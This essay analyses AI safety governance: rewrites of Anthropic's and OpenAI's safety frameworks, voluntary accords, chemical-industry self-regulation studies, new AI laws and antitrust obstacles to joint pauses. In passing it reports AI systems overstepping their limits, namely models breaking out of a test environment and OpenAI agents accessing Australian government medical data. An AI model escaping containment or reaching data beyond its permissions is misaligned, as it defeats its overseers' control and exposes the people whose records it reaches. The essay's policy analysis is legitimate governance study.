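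His larger objection is that Anthropic races to build more powerful AI partly to lead by example, and its speed makes other companies race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that Anthropic has still reduced the total risk and has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes from the record that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

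Recruitment can also spread only practices that candidates can see and that rivals can copy without losing too much. A company can publish a safety report without slowing down, so it has little reason not to if a report helps with hiring. It would lose much more by copying a long pause. In the race models, a lone developer's pause has an uncertain effect on its rivals, and the events of 2026 don't resolve the question. Amodei's call for everyone to slow down came within a month of OpenAI's pause, but the accidents at several companies could have changed his mind without OpenAI's example.

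### When developers rewrite their promises

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not meet the safety standards for them. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate. The February 2026 revision went further by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moving the strictest safeguards into the second group.

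OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The 2023 version had four levels of risk and allowed the company to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "Medium" or lower. The new version kept only the "High" and "Critical" levels, allowed the company to release a High model with sufficient safeguards, and added a clause about competitors.

| | Earlier text | Revised text | Company's reason |
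| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training if safety measures fall behind | No general promise to pause alone; regular public reports on risk and a safety roadmap | A lone pause could leave less careful developers in front |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Limits on release that did not depend on rivals | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The risks may change when a rival acts |

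OpenAI said that before using its clause, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a change that made testing for political disinformation voluntary.

The clause makes some sense for misuse, since attackers can switch to a rival's less protected model. It makes no sense for accidents inside OpenAI, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own models easier to contain. The danger grows if several developers adopt similar clauses. Each could lower its safeguards to just above the next company's, find that its own change made little difference, and still help lower the standard for all of them.

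The clause is designed to let OpenAI weaken its promise when a rival is less careful, which is when a promise would be most useful. Anthropic's revision has the same weakness. Both companies have argued in effect that they cannot safely commit themselves unless others do too, which is the collective action problem that commitments were supposed to ease.

The revisions also suggest that the old promises had some effect. A company has no need to delete a promise that does not restrict it, and Anthropic accepted bad publicity to change this one. Its leaders presumably thought the old text might someday stop them from training a model they wanted to train. The promise may therefore have influenced planning before February 2026, even though Anthropic removed it before it led to a long pause.

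Some revisions improve a framework. A 2023 policy could not anticipate models that break out of a test environment, and after July 2026 OpenAI obviously needed to extend its safeguards to internal testing. A fair test of a revision is whether it would have allowed something the old text prohibited. Anthropic's revision would have, and OpenAI's August 2026 rewrite might, because the company started it immediately after the old text had slowed down a valuable model.

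### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 called for safety controls, audits, and industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded outside evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but not a fine.

Developers have since done some of what the accord encourages. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The company set out procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage from research to release,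 including how it responds to and discloses incidents.

The accord probably did not cause Anthropic or OpenAI to give outside evaluators access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Anthropic's decision on 12 September, more than two weeks before the accord, and Altman had said that OpenAI would do the same. The accord may still have made it harder for the two companies to change their plans, and it could have a larger effect on developers that had no such plans.

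The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

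The absence of some developers gives researchers a comparison group, which they have mostly lacked. In a year or two, they could check whether the signatories had improved their outside testing and incident reports faster than Google and Meta. The two groups already differ less than one might expect from who signed, since Google and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report. If all four companies continue to do so, researchers could not attribute that to the Paris Call.

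The promise to share warnings may be more useful than the one on testing, because companies have a reason to keep quiet about accidents. Jackson writes that when OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. A future accident would show whether signatories now tell the people affected sooner.

### What happened in the chemical industry

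Voluntary safety programmes in other industries have run for long enough, and with enough companies outside them, for researchers to compare members with non-members. The most closely studied is the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which the industry's trade association started in the late 1980s, a few years after the Bhopal disaster. Members agreed to follow codes on pollution, worker safety and emergency planning, but for many years the programme did not require outside inspectors to check that they did.

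King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Members did not cut their pollution faster, and by some measures they improved more slowly. Companies with worse pollution records were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's good reputation.

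A simple comparison like this could be unfair to the programme if members had older plants or processes that were harder to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to allow for such differences and estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Members may have felt less pressure from regulators and neighbours once they could point to the programme's logo.

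The same two economists found almost the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by roughly two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while people downwind bear most of the harm from routine pollution. A voluntary code could show managers how to prevent accidents they already wanted to avoid, but it could not make them care about pollution that mostly harmed their neighbours.

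If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary commitments should work best against harms to the developer itself, such as the theft of its weights or a model breaking into the developer's systems, and least well when someone uses the model to attack a third party. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent restraint partly fits this pattern. Anthropic used its delay to protect its weights, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a liability to OpenAI's customers. Anthropic's costly biological filters are an exception.

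The comparison has limits. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, so a company could neglect its duties without anyone noticing, while journalists and researchers follow each frontier developer closely. The law also requires chemical plants to report their emissions to the government every year. There is no comparable reporting for AI, so a study as good as these would be difficult even if there were enough AI companies to compare.

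### Promises backed by law

Three laws now make parts of the voluntary frameworks mandatory. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based, and sets additional requirements for the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large frontier developers.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for frontier developers | Highest fine |
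| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine in August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
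| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Anthropic could cover a $1 million fine with about eight minutes of sales at its third-quarter pace. A fine of 3% of a year's sales at that pace would be about $2 billion. The American laws can still matter to a company that could afford the fine, because a finding that it broke its own safety rules would help victims who sued it and worry business customers.

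SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework, but it does not set a limit on risk. Failing to follow the framework is illegal, though a developer may change it if it publishes the new text and explains why. Laws like this give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less, because they can be penalized for breaking them.

Developers also keep their legal and voluntary promises separate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that come under the EU AI Act. The company says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes beyond the law. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California. Separating the two kinds of promises lets a company try stricter rules without risking a fine each time it falls short. It may also mean nobody can legally enforce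 the strongest promises, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level.

These documents are the clearest change in behaviour that the laws have produced. Because the law requires them, developers cannot simply withdraw them if a rival refuses to write one. There is much less evidence that the laws have made any model safer. OpenAI broke no legal limit by training Astra, and it reportedly slowed down because of its own framework and an accident.

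Europe may provide a better test. Two months before the European Commission could start to impose fines under the AI Act, Mistral had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The Act lets companies give the Commission their safety documents in private, so Mistral may have complied with the law without keeping its public promise. If its models refuse hazardous biology requests more often now that fines are possible, that would be some evidence that the law had an effect that the promise did not.

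Amodei wants American federal law to go further. He would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and a waiting period before new models help build the next ones, and he would let the government block dangerous models. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to do more in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Jackson makes a similar argument about GPT-6.1 Astra. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but that it should not have been left to the company, because its competitors have strong reasons to decide differently.

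Lifland's group supports most of these proposals but doubts that American law would be enough. It believes that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei believes developers can make the risk very small with the right choices, and he rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

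### Antitrust law and the protection of incumbents

Developers could avoid the disadvantage of pausing alone by agreeing to pause together, but American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional engineering society's ban on members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry could not decide for itself that competition was too dangerous.

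An agreement among three AI developers to delay their next models would face the same objection. Agreements to share information about security flaws, or to use the same tests, are much easier to defend because each company still decides what to release and when. This may partly explain why the industry's joint promises cover testing and incidents but not the speed of development. A developer that slows down alone runs no such legal risk, because it has made no agreement. The law therefore discourages joint restraint, even though it would cost each company less than slowing down alone.

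Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by exempting certain safety agreements or by setting the limits itself. Companies that slow down to comply with a statute are not conspiring. A statute could also bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary agreement.

The suspicion behind antitrust law is reasonable, because companies have used safety rules against competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit in the association's model code. Many state and local governments adopted that code as law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable to the plastic manufacturer they had shut out.

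Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha says it is a familiar charge that Amodei stokes fear to slow his competitors, but does not believe it. Amodei's motives matter less than who would bear the burden of each rule. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it places very little burden on start-ups. A duty to host embedded evaluators would burden a small frontier developer more than Anthropic if the law did not adjust for company size.

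A waiting period would instead make the company with the best models wait to use them in its own research, while those behind it could keep catching up with methods that others had already discovered. An incumbent that wanted protection from competitors would probably not choose that rule. It would gain more from a licence that only a few companies could afford, or from an agreement that froze the current ranking of the leading developers.
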